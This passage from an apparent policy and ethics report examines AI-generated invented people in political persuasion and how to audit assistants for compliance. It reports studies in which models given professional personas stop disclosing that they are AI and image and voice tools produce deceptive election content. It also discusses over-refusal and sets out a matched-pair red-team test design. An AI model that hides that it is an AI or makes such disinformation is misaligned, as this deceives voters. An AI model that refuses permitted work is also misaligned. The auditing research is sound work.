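Kirkpatrick compares deepfakes to trespass. Someone who walks through your garden while you are out wrongs you even if they damage nothing, because you get to decide who comes in. Philosophers call this a bare wronging, a wrong that doesn't leave the victim worse off in any other way. Kirkpatrick thinks people have similar authority over the use of their faces and voices, including the power to permit it. A patient who is losing her speech to a degenerative illness can let a company copy her voice. The mayor could let the campaign generate a video of her, even one that later damaged her career.

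Rosa is invented, so she can't give or refuse permission, and she has no reputation to lose. The campaign doesn't harm her by giving her a second job and a cruel landlord. This is a real difference between her and the mayor, and it doesn't depend on technology or a particular state's law.

The line between real and invented people is slightly less clear for generated pictures, because image models learn from photographs of real people. Penn Today's *These creepy fake humans herald a new age in AI* quotes the engineering researcher Aaron Roth, who warns that synthetic data can still encode sensitive information about real people. A portrait of Rosa that closely reproduces one woman's face is a lookalike, and that woman has a claim. But if the portrait draws on photographs of thousands of women and none of them is recognisable in it, it's hard to say what any one of them has lost.

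The line is also easy to apply when a request is for a quotation from the mayor, since the assistant can tell that she is real. It is harder to apply to people who aren't famous. If the campaign wants a quotation from "Dave Pruitt, who owns the building on Elm Street", the assistant may have no way to know whether Pruitt exists.

### Harry and Louise

Political persuaders used invented people long before AI, often without much objection. In September 1993 the Health Insurance Association of America, an industry lobby group, began a yearlong advertising campaign against President Clinton's health care plan that cost between $14 million and $20 million. Its 14 television spots featured Harry and Louise, a middle-class couple in their forties who worried about the plan's bureaucracy. The actors Harry Johnson and Louise Caire Clark played them.

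The couple were written to say they wanted reform but doubted that this plan was the right way to get it. According to Campaigns & Elections' *Health Care Flashback*, Ben Goddard, who created the advertisements, had research showing that two-thirds of Americans wanted reform, and he designed a couple who could speak to voters as if over the dinner table. A real couple might have held opinions that suited the campaign less well.

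The Clinton administration attacked the advertisements, but not because the couple was invented. The Los Angeles Times article *Harry, Louise Ads Return to Tweak, Fight Health Reform* reports that the budget director, Leon Panetta, complained of "the same old scare tactics" and accused the insurers of rationing care themselves. Donna Shalala, the health secretary, used the couple as an example for her own side, saying that families like Harry and Louise were at greater risk of losing their insurance every day.

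Harry and Louise later appeared in other campaigns. Time's *Top 10 Health-Care-Reform Fight Ads* (2009) describes an ad, paid for by the advocacy group Families USA and the drug industry's lobby, in which the same actors played the couple as supporters of a reform bill. Journalists would have asked a real couple why they had changed their minds. Because this couple was invented, it made more sense to ask what the actors thought. Associated Press' *Remember Harry & Louise?* reports that both were Democrats who had supported Clinton but not his health plan. When the couple appeared in a 2002 ad for therapeutic cloning, the insurers sued, claiming to own the characters, but a court ruled that Goddard's firm owned them.

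The advertisements may have had less influence than their reputation suggests. Columbia Journalism Review noted in 2008 that "press lore" credits them with killing the Clinton plan, although the small business lobby and Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan also had a lot to do with it. But the advertisements still show that people can accept invented speakers in a serious political argument.

The Harry and Louise advertisements support an identity rule less than they first appear to, because a deception rule would probably allow them too. Flattery and Miller (2024), in *Deepfakes and Dishonesty*, count an action as dishonest if someone intentionally distorts the facts, as they see them, in a context they understand to be factual. Television viewers in 1993 could expect an advertisement's claims about the Clinton plan to be true without expecting the couple in the kitchen to be married. Item B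 gives readers a name, an age, a job and a rent increase, in the form that real testimony usually takes. The advertisements are much closer to item C, so they give little reason to allow B.

### The reader's side

Suppose a real nurse called Ana works at the city's hospital, and the campaign falsely reports that her rent rose by $600 a month. People who read about Ana and people who read about Rosa, the invented nurse, come away with the same false belief that this happened to a nurse in their city, and it may affect their votes in the same way. An identity rule stops Ana's page and allows Rosa's. That makes sense as protection for Ana, but it can't be justified by any difference between the two groups of readers.

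Permission from the person shown doesn't help readers much either. Flattery's article for the Blog of the APA discusses companies that let customers choose an AI model of a real actor and give it a script, like a "digital human puppet". The actor has agreed, but many viewers will believe they are watching a real recording. The Blaze's *AI can fake a face but not a soul* describes Scott Jacqmein, a Dallas actor who sold his likeness to TikTok for $750 and a trip to the Bay Area. His avatar now appears in many advertisements, and once or twice a week an acquaintance texts him after seeing one.

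Such advertisements can mislead people in a way that matters, depending on the script. Viewers know that actors read lines for money. But if an avatar says that a product cured his insomnia, the recovery is invented, even though the actor is under contract.

An invented person can represent a real group, as in the videos of invented food-stamp recipients. An identity rule doesn't cover those videos.

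A rule against faking real people might even encourage persuaders to invent people. A campaign that can't fake the mayor may invent "a retired city housing inspector", who, unlike the mayor, can't issue a denial. Nobody knows how often persuaders make this swap. Supporters of the Cape independence movement created non-White avatars because they needed non-White supporters, and no ban on using real faces pushed them to do it. Switching from the mayor to the inspector might still be an improvement, because voters presumably care more about what their mayor thinks. The risk of substitution is a good reason to add a rule for invented people, but not to drop the rule for real ones.

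### Dennett's counterfeit people

The late philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted a much broader ban. In an essay for *The Atlantic* in May 2023, he called AI systems that can pass as human "counterfeit people" and "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes his demand that governments outlaw both creating them and "passing along" the results. His argument, which Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* reconstructs in more detail, goes roughly like this:

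1. People can hardly help treating anything that talks sensibly as a person. Dennett called the underlying habit, of explaining something's behaviour by its beliefs and desires, the "intentional stance".
2. Counterfeit people exploit this habit. Once the public knows about them, nobody can take for granted that a stranger is real, and trust declines.
3. Powerful companies and governments control the technology and can use it to steer people's attention and opinions.
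4. Citizens either give in to the manipulation or grow so tired of checking that they become passive.
5. Democracy depends on the informed consent of active citizens, so it can't survive this.

Dennett proposed watermarks, like the hidden pattern that protects many banknotes, and "horrific penalties" for disabling them. He also wanted strict liability, which would make companies pay for misuse of their products even without proof of negligence or bad intent.

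His comparison with money suggests why an identity rule is too narrow. In Kirkpatrick's example of a forged cheque, the forger wrongs the person whose signature he copies. A counterfeit banknote needn't copy any particular note, but it harms whoever accepts it, and enough counterfeits harm everyone who uses money. Item A does both kinds of damage because it misuses the mayor's authority and gives voters false evidence, while Item B only gives voters false evidence. jmason.ie's *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2026) quotes the writer Tom Chatfield, who similarly explains Dennett's worry as being that if anyone can create convincing humans at whim, people can no longer assess one another's claims and experiences together.

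*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) offers some evidence for the first step. It reports that people were about equally good at telling humans from machines whatever their background, even if they studied language models or talked to chatbots every day. So expertise may offer little protection, as Dennett feared, at least in text conversations.

The later steps are more doubtful. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, argues that counterfeit money mainly hurt the sovereign, who needed control of the currency to collect taxes and pay debts. When gold and silver coins were scarce, counterfeits sometimes helped trade. In a comment on the essay, Tim Worstall distinguished coins made of cheap metal, which destroy confidence, from coins made of the proper metal outside the king's mint, which only cost the king money. Rosa's false testimony resembles the cheap-metal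 coins. But a sound argument about housing supply is equally good whether the mayor, Rosa or a chatbot presents it, so a ban on every invented speaker would stop some good arguments.

Schliesser also denies that democracy depends on informed consent. In practice, he says, parties, newspapers and interest groups make up for what voters don't know. That probably describes large democracies accurately, but invented supporters can still do harm. A tenants' union, for example, can speak for tenants only if people can tell its members from fifty fake accounts created by a consultant.

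His warning about overreaction is harder to answer. Fear of deception can itself damage trust, and he worries that governments will build a surveillance society to keep fake people out. If the city required every tenant in a leaflet to prove her identity, the rule would stop Rosa, but it would also silence a real tenant who fears her landlord.

Philosophical Disquisitions makes a different objection. Powerful people could already manipulate the public with armies of real people, and AI gives them more control and greater scale, so the threat to freedom doesn't come mainly from AI looking or sounding like a person. This argument fits OpenAI's limit on scaled campaigning better than it fits any rule that distinguishes real people from invented ones.

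Some readers of Daily Nous accused Dennett of inconsistency. Under his own theory, a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer reliably predicts what it will do, so they asked why a sufficiently good chatbot would be counterfeit. Another commenter replied that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person. The dispute hardly matters for Rosa, because the model that wrote her page has never paid rent, even if it has beliefs.

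Dennett was mostly worried about machines that talk back. A printed page can't do that, but the campaign could add a chat window where voters put questions to "Rosa". In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), models with no assigned role, or told they were AI assistants, disclosed that they were AI in at least 99.8% of responses to the study's questions. When researchers gave them professional roles, this fell to 36.2% on average, with 60.1% for a financial adviser and 24.0% for a neurosurgeon. Telling a model to play an invented nurse could have a similar effect.

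A court would struggle to identify whom a single counterfeit person had injured. *Unsettled Law* (2024) asks whether the law should still recognise the damage if counterfeit people slowly erode trust without causing any one concrete harm.

### Four rules and eight cases

The arguments suggest four rules that an assistant might follow when someone asks for persuasive content:

- **Identity:** don't show a real individual saying or doing something they didn't say or do.
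- **Consent:** don't do so unless that individual, or someone entitled to speak for them, has agreed.
- **Deception:** don't help give the audience a false belief that matters to its decision, whether or not the depicted person exists.
- **Expected harm:** estimate the likely harms and benefits to everyone affected, and decline if the harms are greater.

The consent rule is a kind of identity rule because it protects only real people, but it lets them waive the protection. The deception rule is looser than Flattery and Miller's account of dishonesty. They describe as partly dishonest a charity video in which David Beckham appears to call for action against malaria in nine languages, although he spoke only English. The deception rule may allow the video, because few viewers will base a decision about malaria on whether Beckham speaks those languages.

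Items A to D test these rules, and four further cases make their differences clearer:

- (E) The campaign interviews three tenants and merges their true accounts into one "Rosa", whom the page presents as a single real tenant.
- (F) A real tenant fears eviction, so the campaign films her and replaces her face with an invented one. A notice explains this.
- (G) A leaflet says, "The city's fire chief supports this measure because firefighters can't afford to live near their stations." It gives no name, but the city has only one fire chief, who has said no such thing.
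- (H) A realistic video shows Martin Luther King Jr. endorsing the measure. A large label stays on screen throughout, stating that AI made the video and that King never said these words.

| | Identity | Consent | Deception | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the mayor's invented quotation | Prohibits | Prohibits | Prohibits | Probably prohibits |
| B: Rosa as an actual tenant | Allows | Allows | Prohibits | Depends on scale and on the measure |
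| C: Rosa as a declared illustration | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| D: the lookalike on the poster | Prohibits, if the resemblance counts | Prohibits without her agreement, if the resemblance counts | Prohibits, if viewers wrongly think she backs the measure | Depends on her views and situation |
| E: the composite | Allows | Allows | Prohibits without a note, if merging misleads | Probably allows |
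| F: the protected witness | Allows | Allows with her agreement | Allows | Allows |
| G: the unnamed fire chief | Prohibits, if a description counts | Prohibits, if a description counts | Prohibits | Probably prohibits |
| H: the labelled King | Prohibits | Depends on who can speak for him | Allows, if the label works | Depends on the family and the audience |

All four rules count against item A, but they give different results once the mayor's press office approves the quotation. The identity rule still prohibits it, and would also prohibit ordinary ghostwriting. The consent rule allows it, and so does the deception rule, because readers who conclude that the mayor backs the measure are right.

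Item B shows what is wrong with the expected harm rule. Rosa's false story appears on only one page and may change very few votes. If rents really did rise by $600 and the measure would help, the story might even lead readers to a better decision. An assistant could therefore approve the testimonial if it favours rent control and refuse if it opposes it. Campaigns would have good reason to object to a rule that made the acceptability of a lie depend on the assistant's politics.

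The assistant would also have to predict events it knows little about. Sorell argues that political deepfakes succeed only under quite particular conditions, including good timing and enough attention from a fragmented audience. For example, a false video that might reach nobody in March could decide a close vote if it were released in November.

Item D is a problem for any rule based on resemblance. Kirkpatrick would object only if software had used the tenant leader's face as source material. Yet one of the court cases he cites to support people's rights over their identity is *Waits v. Frito-Lay*. In that case, the snack company's advertisers had hired a human singer to sound like Tom Waits. People evidently mind deliberate imitation whether a person or software does it. The deception rule also has a gap, because it allows the poster if the tenant leader happens to support the measure.

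In case E, much depends on what the campaign merges. If all three tenants had similar rent increases, a single Rosa understates the evidence. If one lost $600 a month, another took a night job and the third had to move her children to a new school, Rosa suffers all three misfortunes, and readers will think some tenants are worse off than anyone the campaign met. A note saying "Rosa's story combines the experiences of three tenants" would mostly fix this. The identity and consent rules don't cover this problem because the page shows no recognisable person, though a decent campaign would still ask the three tenants for permission.

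Something close to case F has already happened. David France's documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* follows people fleeing the persecution of gay men and women in Chechnya. MIT Docubase explains that France altered the survivors' voices, used pseudonyms and covered their faces with digital "face doubles". Screen Daily quotes the film's opening notice: "For their safety, people fleeing for their lives have been digitally disguised." According to *Protected by Deepfakes*, the filmmakers also blurred the new faces slightly to signal that they were hiding identities.

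The replacement faces, however, belonged to American activists who had volunteered, so the film shows real people describing persecution they never suffered. A strict identity rule would prohibit it. The consent rule gives a better answer, allowing the film because the volunteers agreed to lend their faces. The deception rule also allows it, since viewers know about the disguise and the testimony is true. But compliance with the deception rule is hard to verify, because a dishonest campaign could print "we have changed her face to protect her" beside a tenant who doesn't exist.

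Case G is easy in principle, and all four rules oppose it, or nearly so. It matters because software may search for names. Claude's prompt mentions "real, named public figures", and a model that took "named" literally could decide that the fire chief isn't one, even though voters can easily find out who he is. The test should be whether the description picks out one real person, so "a firefighter" would be acceptable but "the fire chief" would not, at least in a city with more than a handful of firefighters.

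Case H separates the deception rule from the consent rule. If the label works, nobody believes King made the speech, but his family may object strongly. A portrayal is wrong by de Ruiter's test if the person would be unwilling to be shown that way. Nobody can ask King, so the consent rule depends on who may answer for him.

Flattery and Miller are stricter about the dead than the deception rule is. The Dalí Museum in Florida made videos in which the late Salvador Dalí welcomes visitors. Flattery and Miller call the videos partly dishonest because the museum knew he had never said those things. That seems harsh, because visitors to a dead artist's museum can usually tell that he didn't. Their worry is more convincing for the film *Rogue One*, which recreated the dead actor Peter Cushing without telling the audience, so some viewers probably assumed he was still alive.

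### An extra protection for real people

Flattery argues that the consent of the person depicted often doesn't prevent dishonesty. Kirkpatrick argues that a disclaimer doesn't make up for missing consent. If both are right, an assistant needs a rule against deception that covers both real and invented people, and a consent rule that gives real people additional protection. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of how well AI can imitate particular individuals, similarly recommends that real-world uses generally disclose AI involvement and obtain consent.

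This combination handles the eight cases better than any single rule. It prohibits A, B and G, allows C and F, and requires a note for E. It requires permission for D and H, to the extent that anyone can give it.

The consent rule prohibits some content that the deception rule allows. Suppose the campaign makes a realistic, clearly labelled video in which the small landlord says that his tenants should be grateful. Nobody is deceived, but he has a complaint that no invented landlord could have, because he still has to live with neighbours who have watched the video.

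Without exceptions, the combination would also prohibit the advertisement that shows Gavin Newsom controlling a robotic machine, since he surely didn't agree to it. The consent rule therefore needs an exception for obvious satire of public figures. That exception weakens the claim that authority over one's image is like owning a garden, because humor doesn't excuse trespassing. Control over one's likeness looks more like a strong interest that free debate can outweigh.

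The combination works less well for groups. Some viewers of the food-stamp videos knew the women were fake and still took them as typical. A deception rule that covered only whether the women exist would allow those videos if they were labelled. A broader rule would also cover what the content implies about other people, but the assistant would then have to judge whether a generalisation is false, which is often more contentious than whether someone exists.

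A rule about famous people is also much easier to enforce than a rule about deception, so a company that measures only what is easy to enforce may end up providing only the extra protection for real people. The line between real and invented people is a principled reason to protect the mayor more, but it doesn't justify protecting Rosa's readers less.

### When the assistant can't see the page

Both parts of the combined view depend on facts that an assistant often lacks. It can read the request, the earlier conversation and any files the user uploaded, but it usually can't see the finished page, or know whether the mayor gave approval or whether a supporter will later crop a screenshot.

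Philosophers disagree about who is to blame when someone removes a label or explanation and the content then deceives people. If someone clips an educational deepfake and posts it without its explanation, Kirkpatrick blames whoever distributes the edited version. Flattery and Miller hold the original maker to a higher standard. They doubt that a campaign has really tried to prevent deception if it can foresee that somebody will probably remove its label and that the altered version will reach the same broad audience. They contrast this with a fisherman who tells a story to a friend who exaggerates it when retelling it. The friend's listeners were never the fisherman's intended audience, so he was honest, even if unwise.

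Almost no label would meet the higher standard if it were applied strictly, since people can crop nearly everything. A more reasonable test is how easily the label can be removed. A separate line above Rosa's story can be lost by accident, but if the story itself begins, "Imagine a nurse called Rosa", someone has to rewrite it to turn it into testimony. An assistant can build the label into the story this way without knowing anything about the layout.

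The wording of a disclosure still has to be clear. The Flemish socialist party's fake video of Donald Trump ends with him saying that climate change is fake, "just like this video". Flattery and Miller point out that, in a more realistic video, some viewers might have taken this disclosure for a joke.

They also set three conditions for an honest label: the maker includes it, means it to prevent deception, and believes it will. An assistant can add the label for a campaign, but it can't supply the campaign's motives. A campaign that adds the label only to satisfy a law, while hoping nobody reads it, is still being dishonest.

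Refusing every uncertain request would be a poor way to deal with this, because it would also turn away honest users. Suppose 100 people ask for a first-person story from a tenant, of whom 80 are drafting for a real tenant or will label the story, and 20 intend to deceive. If half of the 20 would write the story themselves after a refusal, refusing everyone frustrates 80 honest users to stop 10 dishonest ones. These numbers are made up, and a company with good data might find a very different balance. But asking whether the tenant is real, or labeling the story as an illustration by default, would inconvenience honest users very little.

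The balance is different for an invented quotation from the mayor. Her press office has a legitimate reason to ask for one, but most other people who want one endorsing their measure probably don't. The assistant can also offer an easy alternative, such as a draft marked "for the mayor's approval". The user could delete that label, just as the campaign could delete "Imagine".

Sometimes an assistant can tell from the request how the text will be used. A user who asks for one story about a nurse could use it for almost anything. But if the same user asks for comments from fifty tenants, with different streets, different spelling mistakes and no sign of a shared author, the assistant can infer that the comments are meant to pass as real people's, even without knowing where they will appear.

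## How could compliance be tested?

An assistant may write a false testimonial for Rosa even if a written rule forbids it. Checking this requires sending the assistant many such requests and counting how often it refuses. OpenAI has published some counts of this kind for political images, but they don't measure anything specific to invented people.

### OpenAI's own figures

For Images 2.5, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images and counted how often a violating image would have reached the user. It ran the same prompts on the two new models, Sunburst and Flare, and on the older Images 2.0. These are the results for political prompts:

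| Model | Safe image | Violating image, blocked | Violating image, shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 90.8% | 8.5% | 0.71% |
| Images 2.0 | 89.4% | 9.6% | 1.06% |

OpenAI doesn't publish the number of political prompts. The smallest number that fits all nine percentages is 282, which would make the last column one, two and three images. This is an inference from the rounding, and a multiple such as 564 would fit too.

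If it is right, the apparent threefold improvement from Images 2.0 to Sunburst is a difference of two images. The 95% confidence interval for one violating image in 282 runs from about 0.01% to 2%, and for three images from about 0.2% to 3.1%. A model that showed no violating images in 282 attempts could still have a true rate of around 1%. OpenAI reports that none of the differences in violating images shown is statistically significant, and warns that its automated labels may contain errors.

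Comparing different system cards is riskier still. In April, OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 reported that 27 of 3,112 violating images, or 0.9%, were not blocked. In the September results, the overall figure for Images 2.0 is 1.64%. OpenAI may have used harder prompts, a stricter grader or a different policy, so the rise doesn't show that the model got worse.

The April results also show why a test should measure what users would receive as well as what filters catch. The filters caught 87.5% of violating images when Images 2.0 used its slower "thinking" mode, compared with 96.1% in the ordinary mode. Yet about 99% of attempts ended safely in both modes, because the thinking mode produced fewer violating images before filtering.

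None of this answers the question about Rosa, because OpenAI's results have no row for invented people and list fabricated depictions of real people under "Other". The test also contained only prompts meant to cause violations, so a model that refused to draw any political poster would have got a perfect score.

### What outside auditors found

Outside auditors have reported much higher rates. In late October, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) that OpenAI's new image generator produced images spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. It presumably tested Images 2.5, which had been out for seven weeks.

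The 80% figure is hard to reconcile with rates near 1%, but the two tests measured different things. NewsGuard looked at false claims about real candidates, which OpenAI might have put under "Other" rather than "Political". OpenAI's grader checked for violations of OpenAI's policy, and an image, possibly an obvious cartoon, can spread a false claim without violating that policy as the grader applies it. The best way to settle the matter would be for an independent tester to run both sets of prompts and score all the results with both graders.

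The concern has continued since the election. On 4 December, NewsGuard reported in *Le nouveau générateur d'images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) that ChatGPT's new image generator readily made fake front pages of real newspapers with false claims about European leaders.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested chatbots and image tools between February and August. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, discussed the results in an interview, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). Every chatbot disputed every election conspiracy theory it was given, even under repeated questioning, but every image tool produced at least a fair number of deceptive election images. An assistant can therefore be reliable when it speaks in its own voice and much less reliable when it makes something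 for a user, which is what matters in Rosa's case.

In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) tested six generators. They report that only one company had made real safety improvements when the centre repeated its image tests in October.

The medium matters too, because a company that tests only text would miss failures in voice. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) asked voice assistants to repeat false claims in the style of a radio broadcast. ChatGPT Voice did so 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ always declined.

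Two audits of OpenAI's now-closed Sora app in autumn 2025 come closest to comparing real people with invented ones. For CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025), researchers at Columbia's Tow Center asked six tools to show fifteen public figures at a protest. Grok allowed all of them and ChatGPT about half, while Sora showed only people who had enrolled their likeness and were tagged in the request. For *OpenAI’s Sora*, NewsGuard tested the app on 20 false claims. Sora made videos for all five that came from Russian influence operations, including one of election officials ripping up ballots in Moldova.

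The app declined to put a real politician in a fairly harmless scene but generated video of unnamed officials committing election fraud. It seems to protect real people's likenesses better than it protects viewers from deception. But the requests differed in many ways besides whether the people were real, so we can't tell from them how much that difference mattered.

### Writing matched requests

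A better test would use pairs of requests that are identical except for the person depicted. For example, researchers could ask an assistant for these two texts:

- A 100-word statement for a rent-control page by Ana, a nurse. The request explains that Ana is a real person, that she has said none of this, and that readers should take it as her own account.
- The same statement by Rosa, a nurse. The request explains that the campaign made Rosa up, and that readers should take the statement as her own account.

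OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both forbid these two requests. Because each request states whether the nurse exists, a wrong guess about that can't explain a false testimonial. A second set of requests could leave that information out to test whether the assistant asks for it.

Ana should be a volunteer who has agreed to take part in the test, and the researchers should never publish the results. They also need some pairs with a well-known politician in Ana's place, because the sentence in Claude's prompt covers only public figures, and an assistant might fully protect a senator while barely protecting a nurse. The invented person in each of these pairs needs a similar job, but not one that only one person holds, because an invented mayor of a real city would be a misdescription of the real mayor.

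Other features should vary from pair to pair:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Testimonial, illustration |
| Label | None, "made with AI", "not an actual tenant" |
| Medium | Text, picture, voice, video |
| Ethnicity | Black, Latino, Asian, white, not stated |
| Political side | For rent control, against it |

This gives 240 combinations, though some make little sense, such as a testimonial with the label "not an actual tenant". Researchers can draw combinations at random instead of testing them all, as long as both requests in a pair use the same combination.

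Ethnicity is harder to test because researchers can change Rosa's but not Ana's. To vary it among real speakers, they need different volunteers or politicians, who will also differ in age, fame and much else. The cleanest comparisons between ethnic groups will therefore come from the half of the test that uses invented people.

At least half of the requests should be ones the rules allow. These could include a text that openly presents Rosa as an illustration, an accurate quotation from a speech by the mayor, and a draft quotation that the mayor's press office has requested for her approval. Each request to ChatGPT should be for a single text, because OpenAI limits scaled campaigning and ChatGPT might otherwise refuse for that reason rather than because of Rosa.

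Researchers need to record the model, whether they used the app or the API, and the date. The date matters because OpenAI changed its image rules during the midterm campaign. Since 20 October, it has responded to requests for images of election interference with cartoon-like illustrations, to reduce the risk that viewers take them for evidence. The same prompt could therefore produce different images in a September audit and a November one.

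Testing can break the rules, since half of these requests ask for forbidden content. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026), a study of how well models follow written rules, left out 88 rules because testing them would have required asking for content that providers prohibit. Auditors should get the provider's permission if they can, but the results will be worth less if providers give it only to friendly auditors.

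### Four measures

Four measures summarise the results:

- **Violation rate:** the share of forbidden requests that the assistant carries out.
- **Over-refusal rate:** the share of allowed requests that it declines.
- **Identity gap:** the violation rate for requests about invented people minus the rate for the matched requests about real people.
- **Demographic gap:** the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates when only the depicted person's group changes.

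An assistant can easily score well on a single measure and still behave badly. One that refuses everything has a violation rate and an identity gap of zero, but it is useless to an honest campaign. One that writes every false testimonial requested also has an identity gap of zero.

Many answers will fall between compliance and refusal. The assistant may ask whether Rosa exists, begin the story with "Imagine a nurse called Rosa", or produce a cartoon instead of a photograph. Researchers should count such answers separately. If the request is forbidden, none of these is a violation unless the cartoon still carries the false testimonial. If the request is allowed, a short question takes the user a few seconds to answer, which is a much smaller burden than a refusal.

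The demographic gap compares the two most extreme groups, so it can look large even when the assistant treats every group the same. Suppose researchers send 100 requests for each of four ethnic groups, and the assistant's true over-refusal rate is 10% for all of them. The highest and lowest observed rates will typically differ by about six percentage points by chance. Researchers therefore need to compare the observed gap with the gap that chance would produce, or choose in advance which two groups to compare.

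### A worked example

Suppose researchers send an assistant 200 matched pairs of forbidden requests and get these invented results:

| | Complies with the real version | Declines the real version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complies with the invented version** | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| **Declines the invented version** | 1 | 139 | 140 |
| **Total** | 4 | 196 | 200 |

The assistant carried out 60 of the 200 requests about invented people, a violation rate of 30%. It carried out 4 of the 200 about real people, a rate of 2%. The identity gap is 28 percentage points.

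The exact McNemar test, which OpenAI also used for Images 2.5, shows whether chance could explain a gap like this. It excludes the 142 pairs in which the assistant treated both versions alike, because they don't favour either side, and uses the remaining 58. If it made no difference whether the person was real, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way. Instead, 57 went one way and one went the other.

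Of the 2⁵⁸ possible sequences of 58 tosses, one has no heads and 58 have exactly one, so the probability of at most one head is 59/2⁵⁸. Doubling this to count equally lopsided results in the other direction gives p ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the gap, so researchers should also report a confidence interval, which here runs from about 22 to 34 points.

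The same test shows how little one can learn from the political row of OpenAI's table. Suppose again that there were 282 prompts, and that Sunburst showed one violating image and Images 2.0 showed three. If Sunburst failed on a prompt that Images 2.0 also failed, the models differ on only two prompts, and p is 0.5. If it failed on a different prompt, p is 0.625. Neither result is close to statistically significant.

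The coin-toss reasoning works only if the pairs are independent. If researchers write only ten scenarios and make 20 small variations of each, they have much less evidence than 200 independent pairs would provide, because an assistant that fails one variation will probably fail the others. They should write many different scenarios or use a statistical method that accounts for the repetition. Researchers need more pairs to detect smaller gaps. If the assistant complies with only the invented version in 7% of pairs and only the real version in 2%, they need roughly 300 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

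### When is the gap a fault?

The 28-point gap counts against the assistant only if the rule forbids both versions. Under a rule against deceiving the audience, all 60 testimonials by invented people are violations, and the gap means the assistant is neglecting part of its rule.

Under a rule that protects only real people, those 60 answers are correct and the 140 refusals of requests about invented people are mistakes, an over-refusal rate of 70%. The same results therefore mean that the assistant is either too lax about invented people or far too strict about them, depending on the rule.

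Researchers must decide which rule they are testing before they see the answers. If a company's rules are spread across several texts, researchers should test against all of them together. An auditor who read Claude's prompt but not Anthropic's usage policy would mark 60 violations as correct.

A rule can also make an assistant treat real and invented people differently in allowed requests. If an assistant writes satire about an invented governor but declines obvious satire about a real one, that difference is a fault under a policy that exempts satire, but the sentence in Claude's prompt requires it.

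### How well do models follow written rules?

Several studies have tested models against their developers' own documents. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, using 20 prompts for each of 118 statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its main measure used a company's own model both to answer the prompts and to grade the answers, on the reasoning that the model should at least satisfy the company's rules as it understands them. Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%.

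OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored below its average on the statement about avoiding political manipulation. That result is relevant to persuasive content, but with only 20 prompts per statement, a single answer changes the score by five points. The models are also old now.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test of compliance with its Model Spec. The test uses 596 everyday text requests to cover 225 clauses, an average of fewer than three per clause. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. A test this broad can show whether a model follows the Model Spec in general, but it can't measure a difference in how the model treats real and invented people.

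Rhodes and Singer got a less favorable result by focusing on firm requirements, such as those with the word "must", and using some adversarial prompts. GPT-4o violated OpenAI's firm requirements on 36% of prompts, while two Claude models violated the firm requirements in Claude's constitution on 0% and 3%. These rates aren't directly comparable because OpenAI's document was harder to follow. When tested on that document, the Claude models failed on about 19% of prompts. A comparison of ChatGPT and Claude on Rosa's testimonial should therefore test both against the same rule before judging each by its own company's policy.

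GPT-4o's age explains part of its result. On a subset of the same prompts, GPT-5.5 violated 32% of OpenAI's firm requirements, compared with 42% for GPT-4o.

A compliance score can also hide over-refusal. Rhodes and Singer leave out prompts that a model declines to engage with, so a model can raise its score by declining the hard ones. When they counted these refusals as violations instead, the scores of GPT-4o and the two Claude models fell by at most three points. The effect could be much larger in a test of political testimonials, where refusal is often a model's most likely answer.

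### Who grades the answers?

A large test needs software to grade it, and graders disagree with each other. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had three models judge whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. The three graders flagged 48%, 37% and 36% of the responses as a problem, and each pair agreed on between 68% and 77% of them.

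That agreement rate overstates how consistent the graders were, because graders who flagged 40% of responses at random would still agree about 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. For these graders it was 0.42.

Changing the grader can change a score substantially. When Rhodes and Singer regraded stored answers with two other models, one tested model's overall score varied by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the ranking of the tested models hardly changed. Auditors can therefore be more confident in a comparison between two assistants than in an exact violation rate, such as 30%. They should publish the range of rates they get from different graders.

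Grader errors may distort the identity gap less than the separate rates, but only if the grader has the same error rates for real and invented people. Suppose it misses 10% of true violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers. In the worked example, the rates of 30% and 2% would appear as 30.5% and 6.7%, and the gap would shrink from 28 points to about 24. If the grader instead treats invented witnesses as harmless, it will miss many of the violations involving Rosa, and the gap could disappear.

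Researchers can check whether the grader treats real and invented speakers differently by giving it the same answer twice, once with a note that the speaker is real and once with a note that she is invented. Under a rule that forbids both, the verdict shouldn't change. They can also copy a step from Guo and Wolfe, who wrote sample answers, had people label them as compliant or not, and checked whether the grader agreed with those labels.

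Graders can also read a rule too literally. One of OpenAI's rules told models to respond to emergencies with a disclaimer and generic advice. Graders in *SpecEval* marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, although Ahmed and colleagues point out that CPR would prevent the harm the rule is about. A literal grader could make a similar mistake about case G, the endorsement by an unnamed fire chief.

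### When the rule itself is unclear

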